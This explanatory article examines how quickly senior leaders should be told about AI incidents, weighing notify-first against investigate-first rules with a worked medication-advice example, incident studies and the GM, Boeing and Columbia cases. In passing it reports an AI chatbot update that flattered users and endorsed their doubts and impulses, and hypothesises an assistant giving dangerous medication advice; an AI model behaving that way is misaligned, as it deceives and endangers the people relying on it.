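# How soon senior leaders should be told about AI incidents, and whether notice should come before investigation

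## What does it mean to tell senior leaders about an AI incident before investigating it?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour harms people, property or rights, or breaks limits its operator set. Examples include a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice and a hiring tool that marks down applicants from one ethnic group. Support staff and engineers are usually the first in a company to see signs of trouble. Senior leaders, meaning the chief executive and the heads of departments such as product, legal and safety, hear later, when someone sends them an executive notice. This is a message that an incident has happened or may have happened.

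A company can partly choose how soon its senior leaders learn of an AI incident. It can tell them within hours, before anyone knows why the system misbehaved, or wait until engineers can explain the fault. Early notice gives leaders a chance to withdraw a product while the harm is still going on, but it is incomplete and sometimes wrong. Waiting for an explanation makes the notice more accurate, though it may then come days too late. Reporting to regulators, other authorities or affected people (external notification) is a separate matter, but a legal deadline for such a report can force staff to tell senior leaders.

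### Incidents, near misses and severity

People who study AI incidents define them differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires actual harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) adopts definitions under which an incident leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these is an "AI hazard". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found the field split on whether to require actual harm, noting that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also counts events that nearly caused harm. Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), instead defines an incident by whether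 the system departed from ethical norms or safety standards by more than society or the organisation will tolerate.

The disagreement matters for timing because of near misses, events that could have become incidents but did not. A rule that covers only harm already done gives nobody a reason to report them. Even an event that does some harm can matter mostly because of the harm it nearly caused. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested ten cases against a set of criteria for deciding which deserve international attention. One case was an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. The harm it did was rated 2 to 3 on a five-point scale, but the rating could have reached 4 or 5 if an attacker had exploited the database.

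User-visible harm is harm that reaches people who use a deployed product, unlike a fault that only staff see. Systematic bias is a repeated difference in how a system treats groups of people. A single complaint rarely reveals it because it is visible only across many decisions.

Companies grade incidents by severity level, which determines who is told and how quickly. *Severity Levels*, a public guide from the alerting-software company PagerDuty, defines five levels. SEV-1, the most urgent, calls for public notification and contact with executive teams, while SEV-5 covers cosmetic bugs. PagerDuty tells staff who are unsure between two levels to choose the higher one and leave any debate for the review afterwards. This rule slightly favours early notice, because senior leaders may hear about an incident before staff have settled how serious it is.

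### Who responds, and what they do

The on-call engineer is the person whose turn it is to answer alarms. The incident commander runs the response by assigning the work, keeping the record and making sure the right people know what is going on. Google's *Managing Incidents* explains the division with two versions of an invented outage. In the first, an engineer called Mary tries to repair a failing service alone while vice presidents pester her for a completion time and offer irrelevant advice. In the second, Mary asks a colleague, Sabrina, to take command. Sabrina emails a prearranged list of people, and her updates keep the vice presidents informed while Mary works, before the cause is known.

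The story is a teaching example and isn't evidence of how often this works. It illustrates the difference between telling leaders early and letting them interrupt the engineers, which are easy to confuse.

Three kinds of work follow a report. Triage is a short first check of whether the report is credible and how serious the matter could be. Mitigation stops or reduces the harm, for example by withdrawing a feature. Root-cause analysis establishes why the incident happened. (Usage varies: in Microsoft's cloud business, "triage" means routing an incident to the team that should handle it.)

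Mitigation does not have to wait for root-cause analysis. Google's *Incident Response*, which describes several real outages, says the aim is to stop the impact first. Engineers there can apply generic mitigations, which are blunt measures such as undoing a recent release, before they understand the fault. But a mitigation can fail if nobody follows it up. In 2017 a bug made Google Home speakers request a file about 50 times more often than intended, which hit a limit on the servers. The team raised the limit, users reported that the problem was gone, and the release continued to more devices. Over the following weekend, users lost half their requests. Mitigations had stopped the impact three times before anyone found the cause, and Google's review concluded that the team should have paused the release after the first mitigation.

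### Six moments and two rules

An incident has six moments worth keeping apart. The harm begins. Someone notices. Triage ends. Leaders hear. Outsiders hear. Engineers know the cause.

Someone can notice the harm only after it starts, and triage can begin only after that. The rest of the order is largely open, and the dispute over early notice is about when to tell leaders. Under an investigate-first rule, someone notices the harm, triage ends, and engineers establish the cause before leaders are told. Under a notify-first rule, leaders are told within hours of a credible report, and the cause is established afterwards. The strictest version requires telling leaders even before triage ends.

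The notify-first rule applies only to credible reports, and triage is partly meant to check credibility. So somebody always does a little triage first, if only by reading three complaints and seeing that they describe the same thing. The company has to decide how much checking to allow before it notifies senior leaders.

A middle position is to give the on-call engineer a fixed time for triage. Leaders are told when triage confirms a serious problem or when the time runs out without an answer, whichever comes first. A report goes no further only if the engineer can rule it out in that time. Google's guidance has a similar rule, under which a team should declare an incident if customers can see the outage, if the team needs another team's help, or if the problem is still unsolved "after an hour's concentrated analysis". Declaring an incident is not the same as telling a vice president, but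 in the story of Mary and Sabrina, the declaration leads to a vice president being told almost immediately.

The six moments do not include mitigation because it can happen at almost any point after someone notices the incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout finished on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night. They began restoring the old version on Monday. That Friday, OpenAI could still offer only an "early assessment" of the cause. Under a strict investigate-first rule, a company's leaders would learn of a problem like this after it was over.

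The six moments fit some harms badly. Gomez and colleagues describe "standing conditions", such as the slow psychological effects of chatbots on a small share of a very large number of users, which have no clear start or end. For these, the trigger has to be a change in a rate rather than an event.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI assistant handles 2 million conversations a day and gives one reply in each. At 09:00 on a Monday, its operator installs an update, after which 1 reply in 2,000 encourages a dangerous change of medication, or about 1,000 replies a day. Complaints arrive at 11:00. At 13:00 an engineer reproduces the fault, which ends triage. Engineers find the cause 48 hours later, on Wednesday.

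The table allows half an hour under the notify-first rule for someone to read the complaints and write a message.

| Rule | Leaders hear | Time since the update | What the notice can tell them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify-first | Monday 11:30 | 2.5 hours | Several users report dangerous advice about medication; nobody has confirmed it |
| Triage with a one-hour limit | Monday 12:00 | 3 hours | The same, plus whatever an hour of checking has turned up; the fault is not yet reproduced |
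| Triage with a two-hour limit | Monday 13:00 | 4 hours | The fault is real; its cause is unknown |
| Investigate-first | Wednesday 13:00 | 52 hours | The fault, its cause and probably a fix |

Notification times under the three early options fall within an hour and a half of one another, and notice under the investigate-first rule comes two days later. In a case like this one, then, deciding whether to wait for the cause matters much more than choosing between strict notify-first and a short triage. The value of those two days depends on what leaders could do with them. The table omits when outsiders are told because that depends on which law applies.

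The severity level could delay the notice under any of these rules. PagerDuty's severity levels, like most that software companies use, describe outages. In the example, the assistant is still answering everyone, and only 1 reply in 2,000 has the fault. An engineer who read the levels literally might choose SEV-3, which covers a partial loss of function that doesn't affect most customers. SEV-3 incidents go to the team that owns the service, with no mention of executives. PagerDuty does advise companies to write their own, more specific definitions. For an AI product, those would have to account for the worst outcome a reply could lead to as well as the number of customers affected.

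Even scales written for AI harm can underrate severe incidents. Gomez and colleagues scored a wave of sexual deepfakes and the psychological harm from chatbots, both of which regulators had clearly treated as severe. Both cases reached level 3 in several categories of harm, but neither reached level 4, the threshold for severe harm, in any category.

### Why AI faults are hard to triage

In the example, the engineer confirms the fault in two hours. Real AI faults often take longer to confirm, for reasons that only partly apply to ordinary software faults.

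A monitor that counts error codes can detect a web server crash but will miss harmful advice from a chatbot, because the request succeeded. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about attacks on chatbots, which the network records as successful calls. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. In 14.5 per cent of the serious incidents it studied closely, the service had returned invalid output without any error. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of all incidents in the generative AI services, compared with 13.7 per cent in other cloud services. This gap fits the nature of the fault, since someone has to read a reply to know that it is wrong. It may have narrowed since, because nearly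 half of those AI services were still in development or preview.

Complaints are a noisy signal, though, especially when a failure is intermittent. In August 2025 users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three overlapping bugs. One bug initially sent 0.8 per cent of one model's requests to the wrong servers, and this rose to 16 per cent in the worst hour at the end of the month. A user whose request was misrouted was likely to be misrouted again, so some users got consistently worse answers while others noticed nothing. Early complaints looked like the usual ones, the company's tests missed the decline, and it opened an investigation only in late August.

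Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes one confusing stream of complaints to three unrelated changes. Two internal experiments helped hide one of the bugs from the staff looking for it, who needed more than a week to confirm its cause. Both episodes concerned the quality of answers rather than injury to anyone, but a dangerous fault could be hidden in the same way.

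The same input can also produce different outputs, because language models normally choose each word partly at random. Engineers can turn the randomness down to zero, a setting called temperature zero, but the replies still vary. In the tests reported in *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), exact repeats of a prompt at that setting gave different outputs roughly a quarter of the time with gpt-4o-mini and less than a tenth of the time with llama3.1-8b.

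Part of the explanation is how companies run these models. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which draws on work by the company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that servers process many users' requests together in batches, and that the size of the batch can change the order in which a chip adds up numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order gives a very slightly different sum. Occasionally that changes one word of the reply, and everything after it diverges. An engineer who resends a complainant's exact words may therefore get a harmless reply because other people's traffic has changed.

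Triage can miss a rare fault. If the medication fault occurred at random in 1 reply in 2,000, an engineer who generated 100 replies would have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A 95 per cent chance would take about 6,000 replies. Complaints help by narrowing the search. If the fault occurs only in conversations about medication, and these make up 1 conversation in 100, it affects 1 in 20 of them, and about 60 attempts give the same 95 per cent chance. An engineer with vague complaints, or the wrong idea of what triggers the fault, could search all day, find nothing and report a false alarm in good faith.

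Investigators can also read the logs of past conversations, which hold the replies that users received. Meghnagi and colleagues expect investigators of AI systems to rely on logs more than on re-running the prompt. But access to logs can be restricted, as in 2025, when Anthropic's privacy controls limited which conversations its engineers could open and slowed the search.

Failure to reproduce a fault is weak evidence that the complaint is mistaken, and it should not close the case by itself. The time limit for telling senior leaders has to run from the first credible report. If triage can continue until someone reproduces the fault, a company that thinks it has a notify-first rule can wait as long as one that investigates first.

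## What can leaders usefully do before the cause is known?

The main argument for early notice is that harm continues while engineers investigate, and engineers lack the authority to take some of the steps that could stop it. In the medication example, the assistant gives about 42 dangerous replies an hour until someone intervenes. An engineer can search for the fault and can often undo the latest release, but someone more senior usually has to decide whether to withdraw a feature that earns money, take people off another team's project, warn users, or order the company to keep records it would normally delete. A leader can do any of these without knowing why the model misbehaved.

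There is good evidence that companies can stop many failures without fully explaining them, but much less evidence that telling senior leaders makes failures stop sooner.

### Stopping a failure without explaining it

Most of the evidence comes from Microsoft, whose researchers can read its internal incident records. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) examines 152 serious incidents in Microsoft Teams, the company's chat and video-meeting service. According to Satarin's 2023 slides on the study, faulty code or settings caused about 40 per cent of the incidents, but engineers ended only 21 per cent of all incidents by correcting code or settings. They ended 22 per cent by returning to an earlier version (rollback) and another 21 per cent by changing the infrastructure, for example by adding capacity. Rollback was much faster than a manual repair.

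An earlier Microsoft study by Liu, Lu and colleagues covered 112 serious incidents that software bugs caused in Azure, the company's cloud service, during six months of 2018. According to The Morning Paper's *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019), engineers resolved 56 per cent of these without patching the faulty code.

Microsoft's generative AI services show a similar pattern. Code bugs caused 21.5 per cent of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely, while code changes ended only 7.6 per cent. Rollbacks ended 15.2 per cent. Improvised measures, such as blocking one abusive user, ended another 22.4 per cent, and engineers used these partly because they did not always understand the cause. A further 19.7 per cent of the incidents ended by themselves. The company withheld the size of this sample. But mitigation took, on average, about 1.7 times as long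 as in Microsoft's other cloud services.

These figures support early notice less strongly than they appear to, because an engineer who leaves the code alone may still have a good idea of what went wrong. *Failures and Fixes*, a 2020 study of how engineers respond to software incidents, found that nearly every mitigation appeared to address the immediate cause. One engineer tried a rollback because he correctly believed that a recent release had a defect in how it stored data. In another incident, the engineers left a release in place because they couldn't see how it could have caused the problem, although it had. They could have acted without a full explanation, but they wanted at least a plausible reason to suspect the release.

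An article that the technical publisher O'Reilly produced with Google also recommends generic mitigations. Besides rollback, these include blocking a troublesome user, moving traffic to another region and running a reduced version of the service. The article argues that companies can build such tools more easily than they can speed up diagnosis. But engineers still have to know roughly what kind of failure they face. If a bad release is spreading from region to region, moving traffic out of the first region only postpones the errors. A tool that nobody has practised using may also fail when someone needs it.

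A more recent study is less encouraging about quick mitigation. Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, analysed 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that runs large language models. In 75 of them, engineers only monitored the problem and confirmed that they didn't need to act. More than half of the others, 44 of 81, ended with a hotfix, an emergency change to code or settings. Such a specific repair presumably required engineers to know a good deal about the fault.

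Harm can last until an incident is mitigated, and in the same study the median time to mitigation was between 6 and 8 hours in each month. The slowest quarter of incidents took at least 32 hours in April, 49 in May and 12 in June. The two days that engineers need in the medication example are long by this standard, but plausible.

Few of the incidents in any of these studies involved harmful advice. Most were outages, slow responses or failed installations, and only about 5 of the 156 that Ranganathan and colleagues analysed involved invalid output. This matters for rollback, which should remove dangerous replies if an update introduced them. But if the model has always given such replies and someone has only now noticed, there is no safe version to restore. The company then has to filter the replies, restrict the feature or withdraw it, and an engineer is less likely to have the authority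 to order withdrawal than either of the other measures.

### Microsoft's first hour

In 2026, Microsoft described a three-stage response to harmful AI output. During the first hour, staff try to reduce the harm by blocking inputs known to cause trouble, applying filters or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for related cases, which can number in the thousands, and extend the measures to cover them. This stage depends on automation because there is too much material to review by hand. Repairs to the model or its safety filters come last and may take days or weeks. Investigation starts at once and runs alongside efforts to contain the harm.

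One test of readiness in Microsoft's guide for other organisations, *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, is whether staff can carry out at least one containing action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to learn the cause. The hour starts at the declaration, so the test doesn't limit how long staff can hesitate beforehand. If the engineer in the medication example declares an incident at 13:00, when the fault is reproduced, the company could take its first containing action at 14:00 and still meet the target. By then the assistant would have given about 208 dangerous replies.

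Microsoft also gives a reason to doubt that an investigate-first rule can work for AI. Bad behaviour can arise from a mixture of training data, later adjustments to the model, the documents it retrieves and the user's words. An investigation may narrow the possibilities without isolating one defect, so under a strict investigate-first rule, leaders might wait indefinitely for an explanation.

Microsoft's account is limited as evidence because it describes what the company aims to do and gives no figures on how often its staff succeed within the hour. It also asserts, without data, that needless escalation does little harm and late escalation can do a great deal. The guide says that a team with immature procedures may not manage the coordination that the three stages require.

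Many companies would probably struggle with the first stage. In 2026, ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, asked respondents how quickly their organisations could halt an AI system during a security incident. Thirty-two per cent thought they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7 per cent thought it would take longer. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that 56 per cent did not know. Only 12 per cent said their organisation had a documented shutdown process that it tested regularly. Some of those who didn't know may work for companies that could stop a system quickly, since employees don't always know what their colleagues can do. Still, a chief executive who is told promptly and orders a shutdown gains little if the staff on duty don't know how to carry it out.

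### When a notice is worth sending

A simple decision rule brings these considerations together. Notify now if

p × s × H × T > c

Here p is the chance that the report is real, and s is the chance that telling leaders makes mitigation start sooner. H is the harm done per hour, T is the number of hours saved, and c is what the company loses by sending the notice, including the attention it takes from people with other work. The company has to express c in the same units as the harm.

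In the medication example, H is about 42 dangerous replies an hour, or 1,000 a day. Suppose leaders hear early and withdraw the feature at 17:00 on Monday, four hours after the engineer reproduces the fault. Without early notice, the feature stays on until engineers find the cause, 48 hours after reproducing the fault. T is then 44 hours, and early withdrawal avoids about 1,833 dangerous replies.

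When the complaints first arrive, nobody knows whether they are real. If p is 0.2 and s is 0.5, the expected saving is a tenth of 1,833, or about 183 replies. Suppose the company considers sending one notice as bad as 20 dangerous replies. That is a high figure for one message, though frequent false alarms would raise it. The notice is still clearly worth sending, and would be for any p above about 2 per cent.

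The answer depends heavily on T, which depends on what early notice is compared with. The figure of 44 hours comes from comparing it with waiting for the cause. That doesn't justify writing to leaders at 11:30, on the strength of a few complaints, instead of at 13:00, when the engineer has reproduced the fault. Writing at 11:30 saves at most an hour and a half, which at the same odds is worth about 6 replies. The earlier message has a downside equivalent to 20 replies, or 16 after allowing for the one-in-five chance that the company would have sent it at 13:00 anyway. On these numbers it is better to finish the triage first. Writing at 11:30 would be better if the fault were ten times as common, and might be better if a reply could kill someone within the hour. Triage still needs its time limit, in case the engineer can't reproduce the fault by 13:00.

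H is also an imperfect measure of harm. It counts dangerous replies, and many users will ignore them or ask a pharmacist, so 42 replies an hour could mean very few injuries. H may also change during the investigation. If the fault spreads to more users, a figure from the first hour will understate the harm caused by delay.

The hardest number to estimate is s. The Microsoft studies sort incidents by cause and remedy but don't record whether involving a senior leader sped up the remedy. The table shows how much s matters when the other numbers stay the same.

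| Chance that notice brings mitigation forward (s) | Dangerous replies avoided on average, if the report is real | Notice pays if the chance that the report is real (p) exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 917 | 2% |
| 10% | 183 | 11% |
| 5% | 92 | 22% |
| 1% | 18 | Never |

The value of s might be low for several reasons. Some failures end by themselves before a leader could act. A company may have no working way to halt its system. Leaders may also read the message and wait for more information, which brings back the delay that early notice was supposed to remove. But s could also be close to zero because the engineer on call has already stopped the system, which is a much better reason.

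### Letting engineers stop the system

At 13:00 on Monday the engineer has reproduced the fault, so p is close to 1. If she is allowed to switch off the feature herself and does so, she prevents the full 48 hours' worth of dangerous replies, or 2,000. Messaging leaders and waiting for their decision prevents 917 on average, because it takes four hours longer and works only half the time. Delegating the decision to her therefore prevents more on average if she would switch off the feature in more than about 46 per cent of such cases.

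The evidence that engineers can stop failures without a full explanation supports letting them do so at least as strongly as it supports telling their superiors, which is a serious objection to the case for executive notice. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends a "big red button" for every service that another service depends on, a simple action that undoes whatever started the trouble. One Google engineer without such a button ready narrowly prevented a major outage by unplugging a desktop computer before a faulty change could spread.

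Toyota's car factories are the best-known model of delegated authority to stop work. Toyota says that an operator who sees something wrong can stop the line by pulling a cord, which also lights a board to call the person in charge. According to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which draws on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier, the pull sounds an alarm and turns on a yellow light, but the line keeps moving to the end of the current work cycle, perhaps 5 to 30 seconds away. A team leader hurries over to help. If they solve the problem in time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line keeps moving. Otherwise, the line stops without a further order from anyone.

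A stop affects one segment of the line. Small buffers at the turns, which total about ten minutes, let the next segment keep running for a while.

An AI company could copy this design. A confirmed report of dangerous medication advice would trigger an alert to a senior engineer, and the feature would switch off after, say, 30 minutes unless the engineer cancelled the stop. A manager who was asleep or undecided would then no longer prolong the harm. The company could also limit the stop to one kind of conversation. If 1 in 100 conversations are about medication, blocking them would affect only 20,000 of the 2 million daily conversations.

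The cord works only if somebody answers it and workers are willing to pull it. Lean Blog describes hospitals that set up a "stop the line" procedure for patient safety but connected it to an email inbox or a phone that sometimes went to voicemail. Schifferes reported in *The triumph of lean production* (BBC, 2007) that workers pulled the cord 2,000 times a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and twice a week at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. Schifferes attributed the difference to generations of mistrust.

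Liker's account of the Ford plant, reported by Lean Blog, gives its managers a larger role. Ford had worked with former Toyota staff and created team leaders to answer the cord. Ford's finance department then told the plant that it would compare the plant's results with those of one without team leaders, and might abolish the job if it didn't prove its value. Liker thinks the system could have worked with more time, though he can't prove it. A comparison of two plants can't separate the effects of mistrust from those of money, or show how many faults each plant had. But a thousandfold gap suggests that giving people a cord is not enough. An engineer who could switch off a profitable AI product has more reason to hesitate than a worker who delays a few cars. The engineer would need to know that leaders will back the decision even if the alarm proves false.

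The cord also protects customers only from cars that are still in the factory. An AI system that gives dangerous advice is already in use, so switching it off is more like recalling a car. In 2009 and 2010 Toyota recalled more than five million vehicles after complaints of unintended acceleration, and it appointed an outside panel to examine its procedures. The Toyota North American Quality Advisory Panel's *A Road Forward* (2011) found that headquarters in Japan had tightly controlled recall decisions. The panel also wanted to delegate more authority, but to regional managers rather than workers on the line, partly so that the company could respond faster to safety problems. Toyota later gave its North American operations greater autonomy over recalls.

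### What still needs a leader

By 13:00 on Monday the assistant has given the bad advice about 167 times. Switching off the feature does not help the people who already have that advice, but a warning could reach them. The warning would have to describe a fault that nobody yet understands, and lawyers and communications staff would want to check it. Microsoft's guide recommends that companies set up contacts between engineering, legal, communications and customer support in advance and test them in exercises. Even so, someone has to decide what to tell users while the facts are incomplete.

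Decisions about keeping evidence also affect people outside the engineering team. Microsoft notes that, to protect privacy, AI systems often record little and keep it only briefly, which leaves investigators less to work with. Ordering staff to keep the records longer may conflict with promises to users. Hasty mitigation can destroy evidence, and Microsoft's *Plan incident response* advises staff to check for this before they act, even when the threat is urgent.

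Leaders can also help engineers who already know what to do. In about 30 per cent of the Teams incidents, mitigation was delayed even after engineers had identified the cause, because of poor documentation, weak procedures or slow manual work. Even when there is no time to write the missing documentation, a vice president can pull the one person who understands an old system off another project, or waive an approval that would delay the repair until the next day.

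Somebody must then decide how long the feature should stay off. Withdrawing the whole assistant stops 42 dangerous replies an hour, along with about 83,000 harmless ones. Blocking only the medication conversations would stop the same 42 and about 790 harmless replies, some of which people may need. An engineer can reasonably accept that loss for an hour. Keeping the feature off for two days, against the wishes of the team whose revenue depends on it, takes more authority, as does turning it back on. Because the model's replies vary, one clean test does not prove that a repair has worked, and Microsoft recommends monitoring closely for a period after each stage of the response.

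The engineer can stop the feature and notify leaders at the same time, so a company can let engineers act on their own authority and still tell leaders early. Leaders can then make the remaining decisions over the next few hours. If they first hear about the incident on Wednesday, some of the people who received those 167 replies may already have changed their medication.

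## Does news of harm reach senior leaders without a deadline?

A company needs a deadline for telling senior leaders only if staff would otherwise tell them too late. There is fairly good evidence that people hesitate to pass on bad news, and leaders at General Motors and Boeing did learn of serious faults long after their engineers. But hesitation explains less of those delays than one might expect, because the people who first found each fault thought it was harmless. A deadline for reporting harm would not have made them report it.

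### Why people hold back bad news

Psychologists call the reluctance to deliver bad news the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, who named it, published the best-known experiment in 1970. Each participant heard that someone had phoned with good or bad news for another participant, Glen, who then arrived. Participants were less likely to tell him what kind of news it was when it was bad than when it was good. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, the design was meant to rule out ordinary reasons for keeping quiet, such as the recipient's earlier behaviour or fear of punishment. According to a student's summary (Vaswani, 2014), all but one participant delivered the message once Glen prompted them. A student's summary is weak evidence, but if the result holds in companies, leaders who ask will hear more than leaders who wait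 to be told.

A 1979 field experiment, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, studied how people pass on news to a stranger they would never meet. Researchers "lost" postcards containing good or bad news on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders returned postcards with good news more often than those with bad news, but only when the message was important. The pattern held in every city except Madrid.

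A later experiment with 309 people, *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, varied both the news and how the recipient got in touch (face to face, by text message or by email). Messengers were most reluctant when the news was bad, whichever channel the recipient used. A private fear of upsetting the recipient fitted the results better than a concern with looking good. People may therefore be little more willing to report incidents in a chat channel than in a meeting.

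Nobody in these experiments was reporting to a boss. A boss can punish people for bringing bad news, which should make them more reluctant to report it, but an employee may also have a duty to report, which should make them less reluctant. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

Workplace research suggests that fear of the boss is an important reason employees don't report problems. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, argued that strong forces in many organisations lead employees to withhold information about problems. Their paper offers a theory and reports no experiment. In a shorter account, NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, they say employees keep quiet because they believe that speaking up will bring trouble and that it will change nothing. They cite an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors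 thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin followed this up in 2003 with interviews of 40 full-time employees from various industries. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication* reports that 85 per cent of them, or 34 people, had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. The sample is small, and someone who once kept quiet about a colleague's promotion might still report a dangerous product.

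Amy Edmondson's hospital study is more useful to a company trying to interpret its own incident figures. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared drug errors in eight hospital units with staff ratings of the units and their nurse managers. She expected better teams to have fewer errors, but the better-rated units had higher rates of detected errors. She concluded that their staff were more willing to report them. According to Harvard Magazine, some managers treated mistakes as misbehaviour, while others discussed their own mistakes with staff.

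The study covered only eight units, and a correlation can't rule out that the well-liked teams really made more errors. Edmondson's interpretation is still plausible, and it implies that a chief executive who receives few incident notices can't tell whether the product is safe or the staff are afraid to report. She also found that the effect occurred at the level of small work groups rather than whole organisations. In an AI company, the team that handles medical conversations might report everything while another team reports nothing.

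### General Motors: a decade below the top floor

General Motors (GM) took more than ten years to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. The switch turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position. This stalled the engine and could keep the airbags from inflating in a crash. By September 2015 the company had acknowledged 15 deaths.

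GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former US attorney, to find out why the recall took so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses. The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* says that engineers had known about the stalling since the switch went into production, and that they took possible solutions to two committees in November 2004. In February 2005, the company told dealers that customers should remove unnecessary items from their key rings, but it did not write to the customers. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a presentation to one committee that March, which listed two possible "Best Solutions", neither of which involved improving the switch. GM also rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

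The committees argued about cost because they thought the fault was only a nuisance. In his Senate testimony, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014), Valukas said the engineers who investigated the car in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that turning the key to "accessory" disabled the airbags. He told a House hearing that staff had treated the fault as a matter of convenience until about 2009.

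Some employees saw the danger sooner. In October 2005, one employee's Chevrolet Impala stalled at 45 miles an hour when she hit a pothole. "I am thinking big recall," she wrote in an email included in the hearing transcript, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2016). GM recalled that model, which had a similar fault, in June 2014.

Misunderstanding explains much less of what happened after 2011. By then, staff knew that airbags in the Chevrolet Cobalt were repeatedly failing and that the switch might be to blame. By spring 2012, some supervisors and company lawyers knew that the switch could disable the airbags. GM told the regulator about 20 months later, although the law required notice within five days. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2015) attributes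 the delay to staff who held back the recall until the company "could fully package, present, explain, and handle the deadly problem". These staff kept to something close to an investigate-first rule even after they knew that the fault could kill.

Mary Barra ran product development from 2011 and became chief executive in January 2014. She testified that she learned in December 2013 that staff were studying a problem with the Cobalt, and on 31 January 2014 that the problem was the ignition switch. An executive who worked on the airbag failures in 2012 had reported to her for part of that time, but she said he never mentioned them.

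Fear played some part. One employee told Valukas's team that he was reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed his predecessor had lost the job for doing so. ACC Docket, a journal for companies' in-house lawyers, drew the more ordinary lesson that junior lawyers tend to leave a problem to the normal chain of command unless they are nearly certain it is real. That threshold is far higher than the one in the medication example, where a notice was worth sending if the chance of a real problem was above about 2 per cent.

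A fixed rule could help such a lawyer, who would no longer have to decide whether a suspicion justified going over a manager's head. This seems to be the GM case's best argument for a deadline.

The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, objected that Valukas had left out a May 2004 decision by GM's top recall committees to recall two other models because they could stall. If senior staff already treated stalling as a safety defect, the engineers who called it an inconvenience were ignoring the company's own precedent. Newspapers, including *The New York Times*, also wrote about the switch in 2005. This doesn't prove that top executives knew about the Cobalt's airbags, but they could have asked about the stalling without waiting for a notice.

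General Motors' *GM Receives Extremely ‘Thorough,’ ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Valukas Report* (2014) records that GM responded to the report by parting with 15 employees and disciplining five more. Barra also started a programme to encourage and recognise staff who raised safety concerns. At the hearing, Representative Diana DeGette said a source close to the company had told her the dismissals were making employees more afraid for their jobs. That is hearsay, though Edmondson's study gives some reason to take it seriously.

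### Boeing: an alert that most of the fleet lacked

The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The "AOA disagree" alert should warn pilots when the two readings differ. Boeing meant the alert to be standard, but the software turned it on only if the airline had bought an optional display. The House Transportation Committee found in 2020 that the alert did not work on 80 per cent of the fleet, according to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*.

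Boeing's engineers discovered the fault in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. The company said in a May 2019 statement, reproduced in Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement*, that several of its experts had reviewed the fault and found no effect on safety. They left the repair for the next planned software update. Senior leaders took no part in the review and first heard of the problem after the crash of a Lion Air 737 MAX in October 2018, which killed 189 people. An earlier statement on Boeing's *737 MAX Updates* page (2019) said the alert was "not activated as intended", but did not mention that engineers had known since 2017.

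Earlier notice may not have changed anything. In December 2018, after a crash, a Boeing safety board reviewed the missing alert again and reached the same conclusion as the engineers. The Federal Aviation Administration also rated the risk as low, though its spokesman said that telling airlines sooner would have reduced confusion. A senior leader notified in 2017 would probably have read that the experts saw no danger, and would have had little reason to overrule them.

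The experts may still have been wrong. In their final report of October 2019, Indonesia's accident investigators listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash. A badly calibrated sensor had caused trouble on the aircraft's previous flight. Because the alert never appeared, that crew could not report it, and maintenance staff lost a clue that might have led them to the sensor. Boeing's reviewers seem to have asked whether pilots could fly safely without the alert, but not whether anyone else relied on it.

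An AI company could make the same mistake when one of a chatbot's monitors breaks. Engineers might reasonably decide that the chatbot can run safely without it, and forget that the complaints team uses that monitor to find dangerous replies.

### Columbia: managers who already knew

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia was a different kind of failure, because managers heard about the problem almost at once. During the launch on 16 January 2003, insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. Analysts saw the strike on film the next day, but nobody could tell how badly it had damaged the wing.

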